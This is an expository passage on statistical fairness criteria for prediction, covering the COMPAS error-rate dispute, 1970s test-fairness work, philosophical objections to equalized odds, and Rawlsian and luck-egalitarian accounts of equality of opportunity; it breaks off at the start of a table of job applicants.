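A lender can use a calibrated score and still make decisions that meet equalized odds, because no theorem prevents a score from satisfying sufficiency while the decisions based on it satisfy separation. In the loan example, the lender could give each applicant a score equal to the share of repayers among the people in the same group who received the same decision. Group 1 then has scores of 80% and 20%, and group 2 has scores of 50% and about 6%. These scores are calibrated within each group. A single cut-off of 40% reproduces the lender's original decisions, which meet equalized odds even though the base rates are 50% and 20%. The score does not satisfy separation, since repayers in group 1 get different scores from repayers in group 2, and the decisions do not satisfy sufficiency. This combination will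 rarely arise by chance.

### COMPAS

The COMPAS risk score is the best-known case of the conflict. The table gives ProPublica's error rates and predictive values for defendants in Broward County, Florida. As before, a positive is a prediction of a new arrest, here any score above "low".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
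| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |
| TPR / FPR | 1.61 | 2.23 |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that in the same data, people with a higher-risk score were about equally likely to be arrested again whatever their race. The odds of a new arrest were about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Multiplying these by each group's ratio of true to false positive rates, 1.61 and 2.23, gives odds of 1.70 and 1.45 among people with higher scores, or probabilities of 63% and 59%. These probabilities, the positive predictive values, are close only because the groups' error rates differ, which makes the multipliers unequal.

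Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that some such imbalance was unavoidable. She arranged the formula to give the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FNR is the false negative rate. Suppose COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for each race as it has for all defendants together, 61% and 37%. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Adjusting the score could shift some of this gap to the false negative rate, but could not remove it while the predictive values stayed equal. Equalizing the error rates instead would move the gap to the predictive values. If both races had the overall false positive rate of 32% and the overall false negative rate of 37%, a higher-risk score would mean a 67% chance of a new arrest for a Black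 defendant and a 56% chance for a white one.

Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low. Chouldechova found that the error rates also differed substantially at the higher cut-off they preferred, and that the positive predictive values were about equal at ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one. The negative predictive values in the table are less close, at 65% and 71%, so COMPAS comes closer to sufficiency than to equalized odds but does not fully achieve sufficiency.

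According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made an error in building its data set that raised the overall rate of new arrests (the base rate) from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica's complaint is about, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The predictive values in the table change more because they depend on the base rate. With the overall error rates held fixed, correcting the base rate would lower the positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%.

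The arithmetic cannot settle whether courts should prefer equal error rates or equal predictive values. Heidari and colleagues trace this choice to different views of what people are accountable for.

### Forerunners in the 1970s

Psychologists who studied school and employment tests worked out much of this four decades earlier, as *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by universities that receive federal money, researchers began to ask whether the tests these institutions used were fair to Black applicants. In their work, R is a test score and Y is later performance, such as college grades.

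In 1971 Richard Darlington compared several definitions of a fair test by writing them as correlations, ρ, between group, score and performance. One of his definitions was

ρ(G, R) = ρ(G, Y) × ρ(R, Y).

This means that the partial correlation between group and score, after accounting for performance, is zero. Scores may then differ between groups only as far as differences in performance explain. An older definition by Anne Cleary, which resembles sufficiency, becomes ρ(G, R) = ρ(G, Y) / ρ(R, Y) in the same notation. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between group and performance and 0.5 between score and performance. Darlington's definition requires a correlation of 0.1 between group and score, while Cleary's requires 0.4. The two definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are uncorrelated. These are also the two exceptions in the theorem of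 Kleinberg and colleagues.

Hutchinson and Mitchell note that zero partial correlation is the same as separation when the three variables have a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables). This is not true in general. In the example of balanced scores, defaulters in both groups have identical scores, and repayers have scores in the proportions 20/60/20 in one group and 30/40/30 in the other. The partial correlation is zero, but the score does not satisfy separation.

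Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, worked with decisions instead of correlations. She objected that choosing applicants by predicted performance penalizes a group whose performance is harder to predict, because its members need a relatively higher score to get in. She proposed that applicants who could succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection in every group. If a college's cut-off admits 80% of the potentially successful majority applicants, it must set the minority cut-off so that it admits 80% of the potentially successful minority applicants too. Cole called this condition, equal true positive rates, the "equal opportunity model", more than 40 years before Hardt and colleagues chose nearly the same name. She remarked that it satisfies Darlington's definition, but a college could follow her rule with a test that fails his, because his definition concerns the test score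 itself and her rule allows each group its own cut-off.

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered the full condition of equalized odds, and also the condition of equal positive and negative predictive values. They recommended neither condition because they thought each requires unusual circumstances. They argued that equal error rates require equal base rates, which Hutchinson and Mitchell identify as a mistake. In the loan example, the error rates are equal even though the base rates are 50% and 20%.

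Late in the decade, a research report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, listed equal selection of successful people as one of three prominent models of test fairness and credited it to Darlington. It also warned that minority samples are usually so small that chance alone can make a fair test look unfair. By then most researchers had stopped looking for mathematical definitions of fairness. Cole later wrote that the work had produced no generally agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair.

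## Are equal error rates a matter of fairness?

The COMPAS dispute of 2016 revived the argument over fair error rates, which test researchers had largely abandoned by the end of the 1970s, and drew in philosophers, lawyers and statisticians. They disagree about what a gap in error rates shows. Some hold that fairness requires equal error rates, so any system with a gap is unfair, at least in that respect. Others treat a gap only as evidence, a reason to check whether something in the system is unfair. Most objections to equalized odds count against the first view but do not refute the second.

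### Equal claims

The main argument that fairness requires equal error rates has three premises: people have claims to decisions such as a loan or an acquittal, the true label settles how strong each person's claim is, and people with equally strong claims should have equal prospects whatever their group. If these hold, the loan approval rate among people who would repay should be the same in every group, and so should the rate among people who would default.

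The argument is most convincing for criminal trials. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, imagine courts that convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. They judge this at least somewhat unfair, even if the cause is not race itself but another factor that reliably correlates with it. An innocent man has a claim to acquittal because he is innocent, however bad the evidence against him looks.

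Lending is a harder case, because the lender must decide before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. A critic can say that an applicant's claim depends on the evidence available at that point, so two applicants with the same chance of repaying have equal claims even if one later defaults. In a talk announced as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel similarly argues that it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly. When base rates differ, comparing people by risk usually leads to a different verdict than comparing them by outcome. Much of the disagreement about equalized odds is over which comparison to use.

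### Who pays for uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues defend their criterion partly by its effect on the decision maker. Suppose a lender's score predicts repayment poorly for a small group of customers. Finding out which of them would repay costs money, and the group is too small to justify the expense. A lender that only maximizes profit may then refuse most of the group, including those who would repay. The lender's uncertainty harms the group, although only the lender can reduce it.

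If the lender must have equal true positive rates, it has to accept as large a share of repayers from a group that its score predicts badly as from any other group. Since it cannot tell that group's repayers from its defaulters, it also accepts many defaulters and loses money until it predicts better. Equalized odds creates a much stronger incentive to improve the predictions, because even a tiny group that the score predicts badly can cost the lender a lot.

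This argument assumes that the lender can improve its predictions. It often can, by collecting more data or more relevant data, but some outcomes may be harder to predict in one group than in another whatever the lender does. Borrowers also bear some of the burden, since equalized odds made loans slightly harder for non-defaulters to get in the credit-score study. And a good incentive is a reason to adopt a rule, but it does not show that unequal error rates wrong anyone.

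*Classification* suggests a milder remedy, which is to measure and publish error rates for each group. This alone can push decision makers to collect better data and build better models. If they cannot improve the rates for one group, Barocas and colleagues think this raises the question of whether they should use machine learning for that decision at all.

### The incentives of the people judged

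Error rates also affect the people whom a system judges. Suppose a loan is worth b to an applicant, who can decide whether to take the steps that would make repayment possible, such as saving. If the applicant takes them, the chance of a loan is the group's true positive rate, and otherwise it is the group's false positive rate. Taking the steps therefore raises the expected benefit by

b × (TPR − FPR).

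Under equalized odds, this gain is the same in every group. In the loan example, it is 60 percentage points for both groups. If one group had a smaller gain, its members would have less reason to become good borrowers, and the lender's rule could help keep the group's base rate low.

However, equal incentives require only that the difference between the true and false positive rates be the same for each group, which is a weaker condition than equalized odds. COMPAS nearly meets it when a higher-risk score counts as a positive. Black defendants who are arrested again get such a score 72% of the time, and those who are not get one 45% of the time, a difference of 27 points. For white defendants the figures are 52% and 23%, a difference of 29 points. The false positive rate for Black defendants is still about twice the rate for white defendants, so the incentive argument cannot explain ProPublica's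 objection.

The argument also assumes that a person's conduct can still affect the decision. A verdict comes after the alleged crime, so the chance of conviction can deter people. But a risk score comes before the conduct it predicts and depends only on what the person has already done, so a defendant deciding whether to commit another crime next year can't change this year's score.

### People, coins and rooms

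The best-known objection is a thought experiment in the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person receives a biased coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor has to guess whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other predictor can be expected to do as well.

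Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

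The predictor violates equalized odds, although the base rates are equal and it ignores the rooms. Hedden thinks the predictor is obviously fair to everyone, and concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. The case counts equally against demographic parity and against equal predictive values for yes-or-no predictions. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the case rules out all but calibration within groups as a requirement of fairness. The predictor meets that criterion, since 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads whichever room they are in.

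Nothing in the example depends on the predictions, but Hedden argues that it would still be fair if something did. One could add rewards and penalties for each prediction and result, and nobody would be worse off because of their room. The example also works without coins, using any score that correctly states each person's probability of defaulting or reoffending, even one that reflects past injustice. If those people are assigned to rooms at random, the error rates in the rooms may differ, but the score does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

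In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) presents a reply to Hedden, written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, that is based on a moral difference between kinds of prediction. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas most risk scores are based on what happened to other people with similar records. Hedden's second version of the case reduces this difference but does not remove it, because it still assumes that each score equals the individual's own probability. A score learned from other people's records can at best match the average for the people who share it.

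Hedden accepts that a gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness. This brings him close to Deborah Hellman, whose 2020 article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* is one of the main defences of error rates. As Hedden reports, Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as potential evidence of unfairness. Such a difference might mean that a system errs on the side of caution with one group and leniency with the other. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and about 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). But the ratio also differs in the coin case, where it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. The strength of the evidence depends on the base rates and on how many people in each group are easy to predict, so a gap means little until one has ruled out these explanations.

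### The exam grader

Robert Long makes a related objection in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a draft of an article published the next year. He imagines a teacher who marks papers from two class sections and makes errors at a higher rate in one of them. Long argues that a student has no reason to prefer either section, because the teacher marks every paper by the same standard and a paper would get the same grade in both. The rates differ because the sections contain different papers. Equalizing them would implausibly require the teacher to give some students grades that the teacher believes are wrong. Long allows that error rates can matter indirectly, for instance as a sign that something else is unfair.

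Loi and colleagues adapt the example to use religious groups. The teacher marks 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper truly deserves an A or a B.

| | Buddhist students: A papers | Buddhist students: B papers | Muslim students: A papers | Muslim students: B papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 2 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Graded B | 100 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 102 | 201 | 201 | 102 |

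In each group, two thirds of the A grades and two thirds of the B grades are correct, so the grades satisfy predictive value parity. But among students with A papers, 2 in 102 Buddhist students get an A, compared with 200 in 201 Muslim students. Muslim students with B papers also get an A 98% of the time.

It is hard to see this teacher as fair. The teacher grades 202 papers correctly in each group, but someone who read nothing and gave every Buddhist student a B and every Muslim student an A would grade 201 correctly. The teacher is therefore hardly more accurate than someone who grades by religion alone, and only the error rates show this, because the predictive values are equal. Long's objection is plausible for class sections, which are arbitrary groups. The version with religious groups is better evidence against relying on predictive values alone than against comparing error rates.

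### Clear cases and borderline cases

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel explain why error rates can differ between groups even when one standard applies to everybody. In their view, as Hedden describes it, a fair system treats borderline cases alike. For example, the least promising applicant a lender accepts should be equally promising in every group. But error rates also depend on the applicants far from the border. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

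In the loan example, the lender accepts 32 of the 160 would-be defaulters in group 2, a false positive rate of 20%. Suppose 160 more people from group 2 apply, all with hopeless finances, and the lender correctly refuses them all. The group's false positive rate falls to 32 in 320, or 10%. The lender now violates equalized odds, even though its decisions on the earlier applicants have not changed.

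Treating borderline cases alike does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose the lender ignores everything about its original 400 applicants except their group. It gives everyone in group 1 a score of 50% and everyone in group 2 a score of 20%. These are the two base rates, so the scores are calibrated within groups. With a single cut-off of 40%, the lender accepts all of group 1 and rejects all of group 2, including the 40 people who would repay. The problem is visible in the true positive rates, which are 100% and 0%. Goel similarly says in his talk that calibration is desirable but gives "little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

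### Levelling down

Equalized odds can also require a system to serve some people worse without serving anyone better, which philosophers call levelling down. In Hedden's coin case, any predictor will make at least 8 errors on average about the 20 people in room B, because their coins are nearly balanced. The best way to equalize the error rates is to give room A the rates of room B, which raises the expected errors in room A from 4 to 8 and helps nobody in room B. If room A held 2,000 people with the same mix of coins, and room B still held 20, the expected errors in room A would rise from 400 to 800. Hardt and colleagues value this large penalty as an incentive to predict better, but in this case no predictor can do better in room B.

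The constraint may even hurt the group it is meant to help. In the loan example, 28 people in group 2 get a loan only because of the constraint. Of these, 12 repay and benefit from the rule, but the other 16 default, which can damage their finances for years. Goel warns that requiring equal error rates can harm protected groups in this way.

Defenders of equalized odds can reduce the loss by weakening the requirement, either allowing a small gap or requiring only equal true positive rates. Loi and colleagues suggest exploring a different principle, which would make the prospects of the worst-placed group as good as possible among equally deserving people. It would not lower anyone's prospects simply to match another group's, but accepting it means giving up the claim that fairness requires equal error rates.

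### Does it matter which groups?

Loi and colleagues have a more direct reply to Hedden and Long. They limit the requirement to socially salient groups, meaning groups whose perceived membership shapes how people deal with one another in many parts of life. Race, sex and religion define such groups, but rooms and class sections do not. On this account, a court that more often acquits innocent people born on even dates may produce unjust outcomes without being unfair to a group. Hedden and Long have shown only that a fair system can have unequal error rates between groups that do not matter socially.

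The reply works as a point of logic. Unequal error rates between rooms do not refute the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between races. Hedden himself says that his rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence which features people have. He considers one example enough to refute the general requirement, and it is enough if the requirement covers every possible group. To refute a requirement that covers only salient groups, he would need an example with salient groups.

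In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), as Loi and colleagues describe it, Fabian Beigang considers an algorithm that has a higher false positive rate for one ethnic group because it is biased against young people and that group has more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly flags 40% of harmless young people and 10% of harmless older people, whatever their ethnicity. If young people make up half of the harmless people in one group and 80% in the other, the false positive rates are 25% and 34%. Beigang thinks such an algorithm can be fair in terms of ethnicity, since ethnicity has no influence after accounting for age.

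Loi and colleagues disagree, holding that the algorithm is unfair to the ethnic group even though age bias is the cause, provided that the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society. By unfairness, Hedden seems to mean that a system treats individuals worse because of their group, while Loi and colleagues seem to mean that a system, used in a particular society, predictably leaves one group worse off than another among people who deserve the same. Beigang's algorithm is unfair only in the second sense.

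Limiting the requirement to salient groups therefore protects it from the known counterexamples, but does not show that it is correct. To support the requirement itself, Loi and colleagues rely mainly on intuitions about cases such as the unequal conviction rates, and they acknowledge that they offer no deeper argument for why group inequality matters. They also describe the inequality in the conviction case as avoidable. If a court could remove it only by convicting more innocent white men, many people would feel less sure that fairness requires the court to do so. The intuition supports reducing unequal errors where possible, but equalized odds requires more than that.

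### Group rates and individual chances

Sune Holm tried to give the criterion a firmer basis in the philosopher John Broome's principle that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Sometimes this is impossible, as when several patients with equal claims need the same kidney. Broome thinks a lottery is then the fairest choice, because it at least gives each patient the same chance. As Castro and Loi reconstruct the argument in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Holm holds that if a decision maker cannot satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, it is fair to give people with equal claims equal chances. He also holds that equal error rates, applied to the right set of people, give them equal chances. He concludes that applying equal error rates in this way is fair.

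Castro and Loi reject the second step because an error rate is a ratio for a group and gives little information about any member's chances. Under the adjusted rule in the loan example, 70 of the 100 would-be repayers in group 1 are certain to get a loan, 20 depend on a coin toss, and 10 are certain to be refused. In group 2, 32 of the 40 are certain to get a loan and 8 are certain to be refused. Both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but none of these 140 people has an 80% chance of a loan. Most algorithms use no randomness, so each person's chance is either 0 or 1.

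Equal rates can also hide differences between smaller groups. An employer might have 400 equally qualified applicants, 100 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and accept 80 of the Black men, 40 of the Black women, 40 of the white men and 80 of the white women. The acceptance rate is 60% for men and for women, and 60% for Black and for white applicants, but Black women are accepted at half the rate of Black men. Comparing all four groups separately reveals this, but each added characteristic creates more and smaller groups, until chance variation obscures any real differences in their rates.

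This objection defeats the argument from Broome's principle but leaves the comparison of groups untouched. Loi and colleagues compare the prospects of a generic member of each group, such as a woman who will repay about whom nothing else is known, and do not claim that individuals have equal chances. Castro and Loi likewise suggest that the claims of such "statistical" individuals might justify the criterion, but think that much work is needed to settle this. But nobody is a generic member of a group. A woman who would repay and is certain to be refused gains little from the fact that other women who would repay are certain to be accepted.

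### Two causes, one set of statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved that their test cannot distinguish between two situations that seem very different morally, because both produce exactly the same statistics. In both, the group G and the true label Y take the values 1 and −1, the groups are the same size, and about 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 have Y = 1.

In the first situation, a lender has two pieces of information about each applicant. X₁ reveals the applicant's group, as the language a family speaks at home might. X₂ could be the applicant's financial activity, and it equals Y plus normally distributed noise. The best prediction uses the sum, X₁ + X₂, so it raises or lowers the score according to the applicant's group. An applicant with X₂ = 0.5 has a 95% chance of repaying if they belong to group 1 and a 27% chance if they belong to group −1. A lender that used this score would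 be profiling people by group. Using X₂ alone satisfies separation and seems fair.

In the second situation, the lender has one piece of information, X₃, which could be wealth. Wealth differs between the groups, and a person's chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. The best score is X₃, which violates separation but does not seem to discriminate, since it treats equally wealthy people alike. To satisfy separation, the lender must use X₃ − G instead, and this adjustment now works like affirmative action. Two applicants with X₃ = 0.5 both have a 73% chance of repaying, but their adjusted scores are −0.5 in group 1 and 1.5 in group −1.

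Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the group, the true label, the best score and the adjusted score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only these quantities, including tests of equalized odds, sufficiency and demographic parity, therefore gives the same result in both. If X₃ = X₁ + X₂, the same data fit both situations, so even someone who saw all the features could not tell which situation they were in without knowing what the features meant or what caused what.

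They still think the adjustment is reasonable in the second situation. Because prediction is uncertain, the best score is more strongly related to group than repayment itself is, and the adjustment moves the cost of this uncertainty to the lender. But they do not regard a violation as proof of unfairness or equal rates as proof of fairness. They recommend the test as a way to find problems that people who know the field should study more closely. This is the evidence view, a weaker position than the one many later critics of equalized odds have attacked.

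### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent technical work is often sceptical that fairness requires equal error rates. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) describes calibration as clearly desirable but questions whether equal false positive and false negative rates are. It cites infra-marginality and the sensitivity of error rates to people far from the cut-off, and calls the use of randomized predictions "intuitively disturbing". Researchers still develop and test ways of equalizing error rates, as in the 2026 studies by Benger and Ligett and by Narla, and even people who doubt that fairness requires the criterion still use it as a measure.

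The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. A comparative complaint is about how a system treats one group relative to another, while a non-comparative complaint is about how it treats a person, regardless of what happens to others. Equal error rates can address only comparative complaints. A lender that refuses all 400 applicants in the loan example satisfies equalized odds, but each of the 140 people who would have repaid still has a non-comparative complaint.

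## Rawls's fair equality of opportunity and the economists' formula

Most defenders of equal error rates argue from cases, such as courts that convict innocent men of one race more often than innocent men of another. Heidari and colleagues argue from a general principle, the fair equality of opportunity that Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971). They state it using a formula from economics that compares the prospects of people from different backgrounds. Whether their argument supports equalized odds depends on what Rawls's principle requires and what the formula assumes.

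### Rawls's principles and their order

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what position they would have in it. He thinks they would want everyone to have the same basic liberties, including the vote, freedom of speech and freedom of conscience. They would accept social and economic inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible, a condition he calls the difference principle. The inequalities must also come from offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

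These requirements have a strict order of priority: equal liberty, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. A society may not give up some of one to get more of a lower one. For example, it may not take away some people's vote to make everyone richer, or close good jobs to some families to raise the incomes of the poor. Rawls discusses Edmund Burke's belief that great ruling families serve the general welfare by governing wisely. Even if everyone gained from their rule, including the worst off, hereditary privilege would be justified only if the people with the fewest opportunities would have even fewer without it.

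Rawls ranks opportunity so high partly because people shut out of good positions miss both the money and the self-realization that comes from using their skills in a responsible role. He counts this self-realization among the main human goods. He later became less sure of this ranking, and wrote that he did not know whether a weaker priority, or a weaker opportunity principle, would be better.

### Careers open to talents

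A position can be "open to all" in a weaker sense, which philosophers call formal equality of opportunity or "careers open to talents". According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, it requires that anyone may apply and that the best-qualified applicant gets the position. This rules out hereditary offices, nepotism and racial prejudice in hiring, but it allows dictatorship if anyone can apply to be dictator and the fittest applicant is chosen.

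According to the encyclopedia, formal equality also requires banks to accept applications for investment loans from anyone and choose among them by expected profit. The rule that achieves equalized odds in the loan example fails this standard, because the lender gives a loan to everyone in the middle score band of group 2, of whom 43% would repay, but refuses half of the middle band of group 1, of whom 50% would repay. Anyone who defends equalized odds as equality of opportunity therefore needs a conception of that ideal other than formal equality.

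The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the standard case against stopping at formal equality, as Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich recount in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021). In his example, a society gives its warriors great privileges. It used to recruit them only from rich families, but now any young person can enter a fair contest of strength and skill. The winners still come from rich families, because only the rich can give their children enough food and training.

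Suppose that 20 rich children and 80 poor children in each generation have the natural gifts and the will to become warriors, and that the society needs 20 warriors.

| | Rich families | Poor families |
|---|---|---|
| Gifted and willing children | 20 | 80 |
| Warriors, if only the rich eat and train well | 20 | 0 |
| Chance of success for a gifted and willing child | 100% | 0% |
| Warriors, on average, if all eat and train equally well | 4 | 16 |
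| Chance of success for a gifted and willing child | 20% | 20% |

The strongest always win the contest, so formal equality holds in both situations. Fair equality of opportunity holds only when the poor children eat and train as well as the rich ones. To achieve this, the society has to act years before the contest, and can leave the contest unchanged.

Arif Khan and colleagues add that formal equality allows early advantages to grow, because people who win one competition enter the next with more experience. In their example, a lender correctly sees that an applicant has bad credit and charges very high interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default and end up with an even worse credit score. This kind of compounding can also hide discrimination. If a bank gives women smaller portfolios, they will later lose promotions to men who really are better qualified by then. The philosopher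 Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

### What Rawls holds equal and what he equalizes

Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and ability, and the same willingness to use them, have equal chances of success "regardless of their initial place in the social system". In the warrior society, he would compare the chances of the 20 gifted and willing children of the rich with those of the 80 gifted and willing children of the poor.

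The principle does not require equal results, since 80 of these 100 children will fail even when their chances are equal. It also does not give the other children a claim to the same chance or require every class to produce the same share of warriors. If talent or ambition were more common among rich children, rich families could produce a larger share.

To equalize prospects, Rawls wants schools that even out class barriers and laws that prevent excessive concentrations of wealth. He doubts that any society can fully succeed while families exist, because parents strongly shape their children's abilities and ambitions. His principle requires equal prospects only between sectors of society. If some working-class parents encourage their children more than others do, the children's chances are unequal, but the society may still satisfy the principle.

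Rawls uses "initial place" mainly to mean the social class of a person's family. He treats sex and race as further starting places when a society bases unequal rights on them, but he expects that a just society would seldom need to consider them separately.

Rawls also limits his principles to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions. The principles do not cover how someone should divide particular goods among particular people, and he warns that our intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to designing a society. He explains the limit by comparing procedures. A criminal trial has a correct result, the conviction of all the guilty and no one else, which we can define without mentioning the trial. No trial procedure reaches this result every time. A series of fair bets has no such correct result, so however much money each player ends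 up with, the outcome is fair because the bets were fair. Rawls wants the distribution of income and positions to be like the result of fair bets, and fair equality of opportunity helps make the process that produces it fair.

The current *Equality of Opportunity* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between two uses of the term. Some people use it for a limit on how employers or universities may select among applicants. Others use it for a condition of a whole society, for example that social class does not affect how well people do. Rawls's principle is of this second kind. One view links the two by holding that a university should admit the best-qualified applicants only if all applicants had equal opportunities to become qualified.

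### Talent and luck

Rawls accepts that children choose neither their talents nor their parents, and he calls both equally arbitrary from a moral point of view. He makes a similar point about the willingness to try, which depends partly on upbringing. But his fair equality of opportunity does not cover differences in talent. He leaves these to the difference principle, which lets talented people earn more only if this also benefits the worst off. Without that principle, he thinks, equality of opportunity would amount to "an equal chance to leave the less fortunate behind".

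Luck egalitarians think that a fair competition must also exclude the effects of talent, because people's outcomes should depend on their responsible choices and not on unavoidable luck. Arif Khan and colleagues trace this view to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose that every child in the warrior society eats and trains equally well, and that one who is as determined as the winners loses because of a slight build. Under Rawls's principle, this child has had a fair opportunity, but a luck egalitarian would disagree. The philosopher G. A. Cohen would say that the child has the opportunity to become a warrior but lacks "access" to that position.

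Luck egalitarians disagree about which kinds of luck matter. *Equality of opportunity and luck* (Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, 2009) reviews the debate and describes four kinds.

| Kind of luck | Example | Should society make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Social background | Two people are equally talented and motivated, but one has a well-connected family | Almost everyone says yes |
| Genetic | One of two fraternal twins inherits a special talent | Disputed; some hold that people own their talents and may keep what they earn from them |
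| Brute | The Vietnam draft lottery sends one of two similar people to the army, and that person does worse afterwards | Some would make up only for luck that strikes before adulthood |
| Option | One person takes a safe choice and another takes a gamble | Dworkin says no; others favour full or partial compensation |

Fair equality of opportunity deals only with social background. Fully compensating people for other kinds of luck would be expensive, because it would require a lot of information about individuals and heavy redistribution. Some philosophers therefore ask only that people's prospects be equal when they reach adulthood, and that later brute luck not favour people from any particular background.

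### The economists' formula

Economists need a condition for equality of opportunity that they can test on data about incomes, schooling and similar outcomes. Lefranc and colleagues divide the causes of a person's outcome into circumstance, effort and luck. Circumstance, c, covers everything that cannot justify inequality, such as the class of one's parents. Effort, e, covers everything that can justify it, which may include things other than trying hard. Luck covers chance events that are acceptable as long as they do not favour any circumstance. In a job search, for example, chance may give one person a better job than another, but it should not favour one ethnic group. Lefranc and colleagues leave it to moral and political debate which factors belong under which heading.

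Let F(x | c, e) be the share of people with circumstance c and effort e whose outcome is x or less. Equality of opportunity holds if

F(x | c, e) = F(x | c′, e)

for every outcome x, every level of effort e, and any two circumstances c and c′. In other words, among people with the same effort, outcomes have the same distribution whatever people's circumstances. In the warrior society, c is whether a child's family is rich or poor, and e is whether the child has the gifts and the will. If only the rich eat and train well, the condition fails because, among gifted and willing children, all of the rich become warriors and none of the poor do.

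The condition covers the whole distribution, so equal averages are not enough. Suppose that, at the same level of effort, clerks' children all earn 30, while half of farmers' children earn 20 and half earn 40. Both groups average 30, but farmers' children face a risk that clerks' children do not.

Lefranc and colleagues doubt that real societies will often meet such a strict condition, so they also propose weaker ones. One of these fails only if, at some level of effort, everyone who wants more money and dislikes risk would prefer one background to another. In the example, all such people would rather be clerks' children, so even the weaker condition fails. But if farmers' children earned either 20 or 50, with an average of 35, some cautious people would still choose the clerks' children's certain 30 while others would take the gamble, so the weaker condition would hold.

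Lefranc and colleagues present their strict condition as a formal definition that fits many views of equality of opportunity, depending on what one counts as effort. They do not call it Rawlsian, but they write that it leads to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity if effort includes talent and ability. If effort includes only what people are responsible for, the condition fits luck egalitarianism.

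Heidari and colleagues gave the condition the name "Rawlsian equality of opportunity". They count talent, ability and ambition as effort, and note that it is controversial whether talent should justify inequality. They also added a policy, φ, which is whatever arrangement produces the outcomes:

F^φ(x | c, e) = F^φ(x | c′, e).

In the warrior society, the condition fails if the policy is only to hold the contest, but is met if the policy is to feed and train all children first. Heidari and colleagues apply the formula to prediction by replacing the policy with a classifier.

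### What the formula assumes about effort

Heidari and colleagues read the formula as taking an absolute view of effort. On this view, effort is a single number that means the same for everyone, and neither a person's circumstance nor the policy can change it.

The formula combines talent and willingness into a single number. If a very gifted child with little ambition and a less gifted child with great ambition both score 5, the formula requires them to have the same prospects. Rawls's wording does not require this, because he compares only people who have the same talent and the same willingness.

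Circumstance can easily affect a person's effort. Hunger, for example, may make children train less. If the amount of training counts as effort, the formula compares hungry children only with rich children who also train little, and so misses the effect of hunger on training. A policy can affect effort too. If the society fed its poor children and more of them then wanted to become warriors, economists comparing high-effort children under the old and new policies would be comparing different sets of children.

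Lefranc and colleagues' condition does not depend on the absolute view. They point out that it also works with a relative measure of effort, like the one the economist John Roemer proposed.

### Roemer's ranking

Roemer argues that people are not responsible for the circumstances that make effort easier or harder for their group. We therefore should not compare the number of hours that a rich child and a poor child train. Instead, we should compare where each child ranks among children from the same background. A poor child who trains more than 90% of poor children has tried as hard as a rich child who trains more than 90% of rich children, even if the rich child trains for twice as many hours. With π for a person's rank within the group, the condition becomes

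F^φ(x | c, π) = F^φ(x | c′, π),

which Heidari and colleagues call luck egalitarian equality of opportunity.

They illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Sex is the circumstance, and years of education count as effort.

| Applicant | Years of education | Rank among applicants of the same sex |
|---|---|---|
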